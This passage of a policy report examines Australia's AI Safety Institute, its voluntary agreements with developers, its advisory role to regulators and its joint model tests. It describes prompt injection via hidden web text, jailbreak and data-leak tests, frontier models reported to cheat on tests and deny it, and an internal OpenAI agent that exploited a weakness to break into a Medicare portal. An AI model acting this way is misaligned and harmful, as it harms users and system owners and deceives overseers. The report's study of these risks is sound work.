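| Models for the institute to test | No promise | No promise |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | None |
| Legal effect | None intended | None intended |

Each memorandum is a "statement of intent" that does not bind the company or the government. The parties may make separate agreements on particular subjects, which could include access to models, but the memorandums do not require them to.

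Anthropic's description of its memorandum goes further than the text. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), the company said it would share findings on its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations, as it does with the American, British and Japanese institutes. This would be valuable, and Anthropic may well do it. But the text mentions only "technical exchanges and collaborations", so the institute could not accuse Anthropic of breaking the agreement if the joint evaluations never took place.

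The Economic Index could help the institute see whether hospitals or banks are adopting AI faster, but it covers only one company's products and measures how people use them, not whether they are harmed.

The Microsoft text is more useful on downstream harm. It names a specific problem, companion chatbots, and aims to produce evidence for better safeguards.

Both memorandums also cover data centres, energy and skills. This may give the government some influence, because a company that wants to build in Australia has a reason to keep the country's regulators and advisers happy. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported that Anthropic was seeking data centre capacity in Australia and wanted to make the country its second home for training models. Anthropic's interest in Australia could also make ministers reluctant to press the company for access.

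Toby Walsh told AAP, in a report carried by Shepparton News, that checking Anthropic's models would not be enough because Australians also use models from Google, OpenAI and others. He also urged the government to provide real funding instead of relying on a document with no legal force. Microsoft signed a memorandum later that month, but neither memorandum covers OpenAI or Google.

### What the institute has published

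The research Ayres (2025) promised when announcing the institute has started to appear. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the multi-agent report as the institute's first publication. Gradient Institute owns the copyright and takes full responsibility for the contents, so the report shows that the AI Safety Institute can commission useful work, but not yet what its own testers can do.

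The institute is also one of more than a dozen backers of The Alignment Project, a British-led fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Other backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the fund's size doesn't show how much Australia contributed. The UK's AI Security Institute has announced the fund's first 60 grants.

Australian researchers have taken part in joint tests with other countries, and Liming Zhu of CSIRO represented Australia on the expert panel for the second International AI Safety Report, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

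The "technical assessments" promised in the same announcement are harder to find. The institute may have given some to ministers or regulators in confidence, which would be sensible if a test had revealed a way to misuse a model. But nobody outside government can judge the quality of tests they can't see. The institute could publish the number of models it has tested and its methods for the less sensitive tests without helping anyone misuse a model.

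### Does voluntary access work?

Testing a frontier model before release, or one that a company uses only internally, depends on what its developer chooses to share. Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that developers have shared a great deal with the British institute. The article in Pearls and Irritations credits the British institute's far larger budget with winning early access to major models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In July 2026 the institute reported tests of five frontier models on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Voluntary cooperation had not prevented the institute from publishing results that the developers can hardly have welcomed.

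This is good evidence that skilled testers can do serious work without legal powers. Developers have reason to cooperate because a capable outside team may find faults their own staff missed. Australia's institute has less to offer them for now, though its work with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate may change that.

However, the British arrangement looked less secure by September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give the British institute their new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. If the much richer British institute can lose access, the Australian one can't count on keeping whatever access it has.

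Australia also cannot simply rely on Britain's access to developers' models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists joint research and shared testing practice among the aims of the two countries' agreement, but not access to models.

Information Age reported that the agent that got into the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards usually found in the company's public models. The institute could have tested every product OpenAI sold in Australia that month without examining that agent.

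## How it advises regulators, and whether existing laws suffice

The institute's findings protect people only if an agency with legal powers acts on them. Under the National AI Plan, that role falls to existing regulators, while the institute advises them and tells ministers where the law falls short. This arrangement can fail because the advice may not reach the right regulator in time, or because the law may not let that regulator respond usefully.

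### From a regulator's question to a change in the law

In its February 2026 submission, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources made the institute's AI Regulatory Engagement team responsible for managing the "intake, triage and flow of requests" between the institute and the rest of the public sector. Regulators may send requests, because the government expects them to report gaps in their laws to the institute. The institute may also start the process itself when it finds a new risk through its monitoring.

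AI shopping agents are a good example of how this should work. A customer asks an agent to find and buy a cheap washing machine. A dishonest retailer has put text on its web page that software can read but people can't see, telling agents to choose a more expensive model. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, starts to receive complaints but can't tell whether the agents are faulty or somebody is tricking them.

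The ACCC would send the question to the institute. The engagement team would decide how urgent it was, check whether another agency had already asked, and pass it to the right people. The evaluation team could build imitation shop pages and measure how often popular agents followed the hidden text. The advisory team would then tell the ACCC which agents were vulnerable, how investigators could recognise the trick, and how developers could prevent it.

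After that, the ACCC would decide what to do. It might sue the retailer, warn shoppers, press the developer for a fix or do nothing. The institute would record the response, because the department also wants it to track what regulators do about a risk and help ensure that "no risks or harms are overlooked". Tracking is most useful when two regulators might each leave a problem to the other. If the hidden text also made the agent reveal the customer's address, the ACCC might leave the case to the privacy regulator, which might regard it as a consumer matter.

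The ACCC might also find that consumer law doesn't clearly cover the case. The law forbids businesses to mislead people, but a court might have to decide whether a retailer has misled a customer when only the customer's software read the false statement. The institute would advise ministers that the law may need changing. The Treasury, which is responsible for consumer law, would work on the amendment and consult the states and territories.

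Every step of this process relies on cooperation. Regulators have no legal duty to report gaps to the institute, and independent regulators choose their own cases regardless of its advice. The institute has not published its advice to regulators, so outsiders can't judge how often the process works or how long it takes.

There is a little evidence that the institute advises ministers. In March 2026, officials prepared a brief for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) listed the institute among the teams those officials consulted. The first aim in the brief was to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia.

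### What the compliance promise amounts to

Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would be able to ensure companies complied with the law, which many people took as a promise of enforcement. Pollock (2025), in *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, quoted Joseph Mitchell of the ACTU welcoming a body with "the capability to hold developers accountable". Within three months, the department told Charlton that the institute had no statutory powers and was not an enforcement body.

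The two statements are compatible only if "ensure" means helping someone else do so. The institute may discover that a chatbot gives women worse financial advice than it gives men, but it can't demand the developer's test records, fine the company or order it to withdraw the product. Some regulators can do these things. For example, the ACCC can make a company produce documents and answer questions. Where secrecy rules allow, it could then ask the institute to explain the documents.

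The institute can therefore make regulators' powers more useful, even though it has none of its own. The law firm HSF Kramer expected this and told clients that regulators with the institute's support would be better able to test individual AI systems. The firm advised companies to make sure their own safety practices were technically sound.

But the institute can't fill a gap in the law. If no law forbids what a company has done, the company is compliant even if its model performs badly in a test. The institute could publish the result and hope that embarrassment pushes the company to fix the model. Mitchell had especially wanted scrutiny of overseas models, whose developers may care less about bad publicity in Australia.

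The institute's agreements with companies don't protect those companies from regulators. The memorandum with Anthropic states that it confers no preferential treatment in "regulatory decisions", so the ACCC could take Anthropic to court while the institute was working with the company. Anthropic might then share less with the institute, which is a good reason to keep the institute separate from the regulators.

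Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, argued in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* (2026) that the institute needs a clearer remit, more money, greater independence and stronger powers to hold AI companies accountable. The government has since chosen to give new powers to a separate regulator instead.

### How findings reach businesses

Most businesses get the institute's findings through the National AI Centre, as they did with the multi-agent report in August 2026, and will never deal with the institute directly.

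The centre also runs a website, AI.gov.au, for small and medium-sized businesses, according to GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. The government had promised in the National AI Plan to put guidance, training and examples in one place.

This division of labour makes sense. A shop owner has little use for knowing how often an agent obeys hidden text, but can easily follow advice to make the agent ask before it spends more than $200. A bank's security staff would want the test results, so the institute needs to keep publishing technical versions too, as it did in August.

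Businesses are free to ignore the centre's guidance. For example, its *Being clear about AI-generated content* recommends three ways to mark what AI has made: a visible label, a watermark that lets others trace the content, and a description stored inside the file. The sixth of the proposed mandatory guardrails would have made some labelling compulsory for high-risk systems. An honest business may do much the same whether labelling is voluntary or compulsory, but a business that uses AI to write fake customer reviews does not intend to label them, and only the ACCC can act against it.

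### Who regulates AI now

No single Australian regulator is responsible for AI. The main ones each apply a general law to whatever AI turns up in their field.

| Regulator | Main law | A known gap |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner | Online Safety Act 2021 | Until the November 2026 amendments, no general duty on services to prevent harm |
| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) | Privacy Act 1988 | Most businesses with turnover of $3 million or less are exempt |
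| ACCC | Competition and Consumer Act 2010 | Unclear how well the law handles personalised pricing and purchases by AI agents |
| Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Corporations Act 2001 | No specific rule on testing AI for bias |
| Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) | Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 | Some definitions don't suit software that several companies build and change |
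| Fair Work Commission and Fair Work Ombudsman | Fair Work Act 2009 | No check on hiring or monitoring software before employers use it |

In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay $343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women, in a case brought by the eSafety Commissioner. The commissioner did not need a new law about AI because the Online Safety Act covers altered images as well as real ones. But the penalty came long after the man had posted the images, and the case did not stop companies from offering tools that make them.

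The OAIC had less success against Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. In 2021 the Information Commissioner found that Clearview had breached Australians' privacy, and ordered it to stop collecting their images and delete those it held. Clearview appealed, then withdrew the appeal. In August 2024 the Privacy Commissioner decided that further action was not warranted, noting that regulators elsewhere were already pursuing the company. The Privacy Act plainly applied to Clearview, but the OAIC had few ways to make a company with no office in Australia comply.

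Consumer law has also worked against a misleading algorithm. The hotel comparison site Trivago told people it would help them find the cheapest room, but its ranking system favoured booking sites that paid it more. The ACCC sued in 2018, and the Federal Court imposed a penalty of $44.7 million in 2022. Computer scientists gave evidence to the court on how the ranking worked. The institute could help a regulator obtain this kind of evidence, which might save months of technical work, but the litigation could probably still take years.

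In financial services, ASIC reviewed 23 companies in 2024 and found 624 uses of AI that affected or could affect consumers. Nearly half the companies had no policy that covered bias or fairness to consumers. ASIC warned that companies were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it. Licensed financial companies must act "efficiently, honestly and fairly" whether or not they use AI, but the law doesn't specify how to check a model for bias.

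The TGA has had to decide when software becomes a medical device. Many doctors now use AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and write up the notes. The TGA does not consider a scribe a medical device if it only transcribes, but does if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment. The supplier must then get it onto the official register before selling it. This is a sensible use of existing law, but it means a software update could turn an unregulated product into a regulated one, so the TGA has to keep monitoring products after their launch.

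In 2025 the Finance Sector Union disputed 45 job cuts that the Commonwealth Bank had announced after introducing an AI system to answer customers' calls. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, arguing that calls were increasing. The bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. These employees benefited from having a union that knew what was happening, whereas the rejected applicants in the supermarket example have no union to speak for them.

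Those applicants would have to rely on discrimination law. The Australian Human Rights Commission can investigate a complaint and try to settle it, but it can't decide the case. An applicant who gets no settlement has to go to court.

These cases support the government's claim that existing laws often cover AI, as they did with the deepfakes, Clearview and Trivago, but they give much less reason for confidence in enforcement. The regulators mostly acted after people had suffered harm, and Clearview shows that even a successful finding may achieve little against a company overseas. The institute can help regulators understand AI systems, but it can't give them more lawyers or extend their powers.

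### What the reviews of existing law found

The government could cite three reviews when it chose to rely on existing laws instead of the proposed guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that the Treasury had found only "minor opportunities to clarify existing rules" in consumer law. The government promised to consult the states and territories on these clarifications and make them "when appropriate".

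One source of uncertainty in consumer law is that its guarantees differ for goods and services. Goods must be of acceptable quality, while a business that provides a service must use due care and skill. The law treats software as goods, but most people use chatbots over the internet, which looks more like a service. A customer who gets a badly wrong answer might therefore have to show that the company was careless, rather than that the product was bad.

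The health department and the TGA had likewise seen a need for only minor changes, although the health review was still under way.

These results are encouraging, and they come from people who know the laws well. But each agency was reviewing laws that it or its own minister administered, and may have been inclined to think well of them. Even where a law applies to AI, an ordinary person may not be able to use it. The customer who got the bad answer still has to prove what the chatbot told her and why it was wrong, often in a claim against an overseas company.

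Ministers seem to have seen a broader analysis too. The freedom of information log of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists an attachment to a Cabinet submission on "artificial intelligence gap analysis", but gives no findings. If the analysis covered hiring and discrimination, publishing it would help settle whether the government had good reason to set the guardrails aside.

### The five priorities of July 2026

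On 20 July 2026, less than eight months after the plan, six ministers announced five AI safety priorities. Rowland and colleagues presented them as a way to "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts", not as a change of direction. The table compares each commitment with the history of the idea behind it, based mostly on Fraser's account.

| Priority | Commitment in July 2026 | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
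| Digital duty of care | Pass a law that makes companies prevent foreseeable harm | Promised in late 2024 |
| Privacy | Consult on a second round of reform | The Attorney-General committed to this consultation in 2024 |
| Workplace | Pursue AI safety through a forum of government, employers and unions | One of five priorities the forum had already agreed |
| Consumer law | Examine options on surveillance pricing and shopping by AI agents | In October 2025 the Treasury had found the law broadly adequate |
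| Automated decisions | Develop a framework for federal agencies | Recommended by a royal commission in July 2023 |

Only the duty of care came with a promise to legislate. The other commitments were to consult, discuss, examine or develop something. They may still lead to new laws, but they gave people no new rights in July.

Privacy reform was already further along than it appears from the July list. The law firm Gadens expected the second round to include a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy and a privacy code for children, but Parliament had provided for both in its first round of amendments in 2024. The second round is more likely to cover questions the first left open, such as when companies need consent and how much personal information they may collect.

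Another part of the 2024 amendments takes effect on 10 December 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). Organisations will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. This improves transparency, and it applies to simple software as well as AI. However, few people read a privacy policy before applying for a job, and the rule doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of a decision about them.

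In consumer law, the government is looking at surveillance pricing, where a company uses AI and personal data to estimate the most each customer will pay. A travel site might charge more to someone whose phone battery is low, assuming she is in a hurry. Charging people different prices is generally legal if the company doesn't mislead them or discriminate on a ground such as race. Consumer law could therefore apply fully to AI, as the Treasury says, and still need to change, as the ministers say.

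The proposal on automated decisions follows the Robodebt scheme, in which the government used automated calculations of average income to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme was unlawful from the start, and didn't involve modern AI. A royal commission recommended in July 2023 that the government reform the law on automated decisions, and three years later ministers were promising to develop a framework.

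Meanwhile, federal agencies have had to follow a policy on responsible AI, which since February 2025 has required many of them to publish a statement about how they use AI. *AI transparency in practice*, an assessment of their compliance, found that the statements were harder to find than they should have been, and that very few agencies provided the direct link recommended by the government's digital agency. A framework for automated decisions will need someone to enforce it if agencies are this careless with a short public statement.

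### A duty to prevent harm online

Parliament passed the digital duty of care on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate. It applies to social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026). These services must now act against foreseeable harm instead of waiting for complaints.

Companies will have to assess their risks in writing every year and do more to protect users under 18 from material such as pornography and content about suicide (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). Fines can reach $109 million or 5 per cent of global revenue (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026), so a company with revenue of $100 billion could be fined up to $5 billion.

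To get the bill through the Senate, the government had to make concessions to the Greens, including a right for users to sue companies themselves. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT, noted in a university media release that the original scheme focused on prevention and gave people no dedicated way to claim compensation (quoted in So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Supporters of the guardrails had discussed a similar right in 2024.

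In October, the House also added a provision on companion chatbots. It covers chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot "in place of human relationships", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). A chatbot that is merely friendly would not be covered, because it would not meet the second condition.

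The eSafety Commissioner will need technical help to apply this. A company may state in its risk assessment that its chatbot discourages dependence, and someone has to check that claim. The institute could run long test conversations in which a simulated teenager talks about giving up her friends, and record how the chatbot responds. Its planned research with Microsoft on emotional dependency could also help the commissioner decide when a chatbot's friendliness becomes harmful. Helping the commissioner may be the best early test of whether the institute's advice is useful.

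Opponents think the law is too vague and threatens free speech. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, complained of "undefined concepts of harm", and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a duty that must cover future services. But companies that are unsure what the duty requires may remove lawful material to be safe, so clear guidance from the commissioner will be very important.

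The government first announced the duty two years before the law passed and consulted on it between November 2025 and January 2026, it told a Senate committee. It then gave the public only two weeks in September to comment on the draft text, according to its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) page. Parliament passed the bill about nine weeks after comments closed.

### Whether this counts as existing law

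People who favour relying on existing laws see the July priorities as evidence that the system works. Ministers found specific problems and set out to update the privacy, consumer and online safety laws that already dealt with them, and they did not need an AI Act to do so. The duty of care covers chatbots and social media sites in the same way, which is how the Productivity Commission thinks such laws should work.

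Fraser thinks the priorities are mostly old policies that the government had neglected for months or years and then relabelled as AI safety. He also criticises the government for never acknowledging that it had changed its mind about existing laws, and thinks nobody is responsible for making the five priorities work together. But he calls the duty of care a "possible bright spot" because it could apply to many kinds of AI harm.

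Much of this disagreement comes from combining the question of whether rules should be specific to AI with the question of whether companies should have to act before anyone is harmed. The duty of care supports the government's position on the first question, since Parliament amended a general law, but it supports the position of the guardrails' supporters on the second. Annual risk assessments and duties to reduce foreseeable harm closely resemble the second and fourth guardrails, and the government adopted them because complaints and takedown notices had not protected people well enough.

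So the laws that existed in December 2025 were not sufficient, at least for online services, and the government accepted this by changing them. It may also be accepting that laws in other fields are insufficient. After the Medicare breach, the rapid review raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). But supporters of relying on existing laws can reasonably reply that they always proposed changing a law once a gap appeared.

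Sector-by-sector regulation has been slow, which weakens that reply. Charlton had described it as "faster rules", yet the duty of care took two years and the work on automated decisions has taken more than three. The guardrails were no quicker, as the government spent two and a half years on them and produced no law. An AI Act might also have taken years to pass, but it would have covered hiring, lending and health care at once, while the present approach needs a minister to take an interest in each one.

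The duty of care covers harmful material and conduct online, so it is unlikely to help a job applicant whom the supermarket's software ranks unfairly, and the July priority on automated decisions applies only to federal agencies. From 10 December, she may be able to learn from the supermarket's privacy policy that software helps choose its staff. To find out why it rejected her, she will probably still have to make a complaint, and the supermarket may not be able to explain.

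## What membership of the international network involves

Most of the AI models Australians use come from overseas, and institutes in other countries test many of the same ones. Australia has worked with these institutes since November 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). When ministers announced the Australian institute, they said the country had promised its partners to create one, but the documents Australia signed contained a weaker commitment.

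### What Australia signed

Husic and the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, represented Australia at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. They also put "developing relevant public sector capability" on their agenda. Either an institute or a team inside an existing department could provide this capability. In *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, the industry department said Australia would share its expertise with Britain's planned institute, but did not mention an Australian one.

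At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries, including Australia, and the European Union went further and agreed to "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the industry department's copy of the texts. Under this wording, a research programme alone was enough. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The UK government described this at the time as a commitment to work together to launch one.

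In the Seoul texts, Australia promised to cooperate but did not promise to build an institute. Yet Ayres told reporters in November 2025 that Australia had signed up "to deliver our own AI Safety Institute", and Charlton said the government had "committed to establish" one at Seoul. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was more accurate the day before, when it told Ayres that the announcement would reaffirm a "commitment to collaborate with international partners". HSF Kramer also read the texts as a commitment to strengthen cooperation. Ministers may have made a stronger commitment to other countries in private, but Ayres and Charlton didn't point to one.

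Based on the published texts, the government did not break a promise by waiting eighteen months. But since ministers call the institute a Seoul commitment, people can reasonably ask why it took so long.

### A member without an institute

A country could join the network without having an institute, but signing at Seoul did not make it a member. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then named, described its members in its mission statement as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". Australia joined as the second kind of member, with the industry department as its office. Germany and Italy had signed the same texts as Australia but were only potential members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by the American think tank CSIS.

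Chelle Adamson, an official who was later acting head of the AI governance branch at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, represented Australia when the network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025. The network published a research agenda for that meeting on managing the risks of AI-generated content, and the department reported that Australia and Canada had led work on it. The department relied on outside researchers, including CSIRO's data science arm, Data61, and the Gradient Institute, for technical work.

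Australia therefore did useful work in the network without an institute. However, researchers who join for one exercise may not be available when a regulator needs help the following month. An institute with permanent staff can keep the tools and the experience.

Critics, including Husic, complained mainly about the delay. The institute opened a little over two years after the Seoul summit.

### How the network works

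The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the United States was the first chair, and the early priorities were AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. Members usually meet alongside a research conference or an AI summit, and their technical staff work together between meetings. During the first joint test, for example, experts from three countries spoke every week.

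At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members removed "safety" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described it as part of a wider trend. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Australia had announced an institute with "safety" in its name less than two weeks before the meeting.

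The new name describes the joint tests well, because they had always been about how to measure AI. It is a poorer description of the work on AI-generated content, which Australia had helped lead.

In July 2026 the network published *Best Practice* (NAAIMES 2026), a guide to testing language models automatically. Members had discussed the subject at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego. CAISI said the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts, including a draft guide it had just released for comment. Australia has a say in these methods, but members with more testers are likely to have more influence.

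### Three joint tests

The website of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three joint exercises, on general-purpose models, different languages and AI agents. All took place before the institute existed.

| | General-purpose model | Languages | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two models on fraud and data leaks, two on hacking (all unnamed) |
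| Test material | Three public benchmarks | More than 6,000 translated prompts, in ten languages including English | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and 119 hacking puzzles |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| Australia's part | No specific role recorded | Ran and assessed tests in Mandarin | Assessed tests in Mandarin and ran hacking tests |

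The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) designed the pilot to compare testing methods, using an openly available model from Meta. Testers in three countries gave the model the same set of school mathematics problems. It scored about 96 per cent in the American test and about 95 per cent in the British one, but 89.9 per cent in Singapore's. When the teams compared their code, they found differences in how long an answer they allowed and how their software extracted the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

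The three teams also tested reading comprehension, using some questions that had no answer. Scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team got the highest score, having told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions. A regulator should therefore be careful with a company's test scores unless it knows how the company ran the test.

Australia may have contributed little to the pilot. The network credits "input from other Network Members" without naming them. The industry department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the language exercise rather than the pilot, despite its title.

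### Do safeguards work in Mandarin?

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the language exercise, which tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, and defences against jailbreaks were the weakest. Surprisingly, the English responses on privacy were worse than those in several other languages.

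Australia ran its own tests in Mandarin, the most common language in Australian homes after English, and wrote the analysis with help from Data61. The two models gave acceptable responses to jailbreaks in Mandarin 65 and 67 per cent of the time. The Australian team also found that the models could miss part of a problem. When asked about taking revenge on drug buyers who hadn't paid, both models objected to the revenge but did not mention that selling the drugs was illegal.

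The exercise also tested AI judges, which are models that mark other models' answers. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin responses and 18.9 per cent of the Japanese ones. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and suggested getting legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it still helped the user. An institute as small as Australia's will need AI judges to mark thousands of answers, so it needs to know where they make mistakes.

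### Tests of AI agents

Agents are harder to test because they take actions as well as give answers. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

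The agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, couldn't use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The AI judges also did worse than in the language exercise, disagreeing with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

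In the Mandarin analysis, Australia reported that the better agent resisted hidden instructions to leak information in 84 per cent of tasks in English but only 56 per cent in Mandarin. There were probably only about 25 such tasks in each language, so the gap amounts to about seven tasks, and the testers ran each task once. The gap is a good reason to run a larger test in Mandarin before drawing conclusions.

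Some agents seemed to realise the situation was artificial. One agent created a false identity, applied for a US social security number with it, and then advised the user to use such "simulations" responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English and attributed many of them to unrealistic tools.

Australia made its largest contribution in the hacking tests. It was one of only three members to run them (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The agents had to find text hidden in a computer system, with ten attempts at each puzzle. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see how much each affected the score.

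Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. In 81 per cent of its failures on the harder puzzles, one agent used up its token allowance without getting much closer to an answer. The other often stopped early. The choice of puzzles affected the results much more than any setting did.

The testers also found faults in the tests. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On the easier set of puzzles, they found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one agent's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Such faults can make an agent look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look more capable.

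The published report's summary of findings mistakenly swaps the results for two models. The detailed analysis found that Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. The advice to tune the settings for each model still holds.

In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the industry department says the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The results are still best used for improving methods. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what the institute would find today.

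### Bilateral ties and the International AI Safety Report

Australia also works with some countries bilaterally. The May 2026 agreements with the UK and Canada matter most to the institute. The National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources also lists a memorandum with Singapore on AI, partnerships with the UK and South Korea on cyber and critical technologies, and an arrangement with India on joint research and standards. Singapore could be especially useful to the institute because it has led the network's work on testing in different languages.

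The plan also includes an agreement to develop a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States. Most frontier developers are American, so a testing agreement with the US would be very valuable to Australia. But the department describes the deal as covering cooperation and investment in AI, quantum and other technologies, and doesn't mention access to test results.

Australian experts have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a decision at Bletchley to publish regular summaries of frontier AI research. More than 100 independent experts contributed, including a panel nominated by more than 30 countries. Australia first nominated Bronwyn Fox to the panel, and later Liming Zhu. The report gives the institute a reliable evidence summary that it could not easily produce alone. But the report takes time to write, so it is less useful to a regulator that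 needs advice on a newly released model.

### What a small institute gains

The clearest benefit of membership is help with testing methods. Singapore's testers might not have noticed the problem with their mathematics score if they had worked alone. The Australian institute has few people to check its work, and other members can run the same tests and compare results. If it tests models in Aboriginal languages, it can also reuse the network's guides to translation and marking. It would need to work with people who speak those languages, because Vij and colleagues found that literal translation was not enough.

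Membership could also bring early warnings, but there is little public evidence that it has. In the Seoul statement, leaders said cooperation "may include" monitoring safety incidents and sharing information about models' risks "as appropriate", so each member can decide what to share. Members may warn each other in confidence, but news of the Medicare breach came from OpenAI, not from a partner institute.

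As a founding member, Australia can also comment on testing methods before other countries adopt them, and its work on the hacking tests gives its partners a reason to listen. Australia will keep this influence only if the institute keeps contributing, which will be difficult on its current budget.

The network can't give the institute access to unreleased models. The joint tests mainly used models anyone could download, and a partner may be unable to share what it finds in a new model if the developer gave the partner access in confidence.

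Membership also gives Australia no authority over AI companies. The members agreed to cooperate on science, and none of the documents Australia signed lets members order a developer to hand over records, fix a model or delay its release.

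## What the OpenAI breach of a Medicare portal showed

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The government did not find out until September. Information Age describes the breach as the first of its kind in Australia. It happened less than three weeks after the institute opened, making it an early test of the government's chosen arrangement, in which an institute without powers advises agencies that rely on existing law.

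Most of the detail about the government's response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled them in Parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

### What the agent did

OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task on medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the national health statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia portal, where it found a weakness and used it to get past the public pages. Information Age puts the breach at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date Albanese has used.

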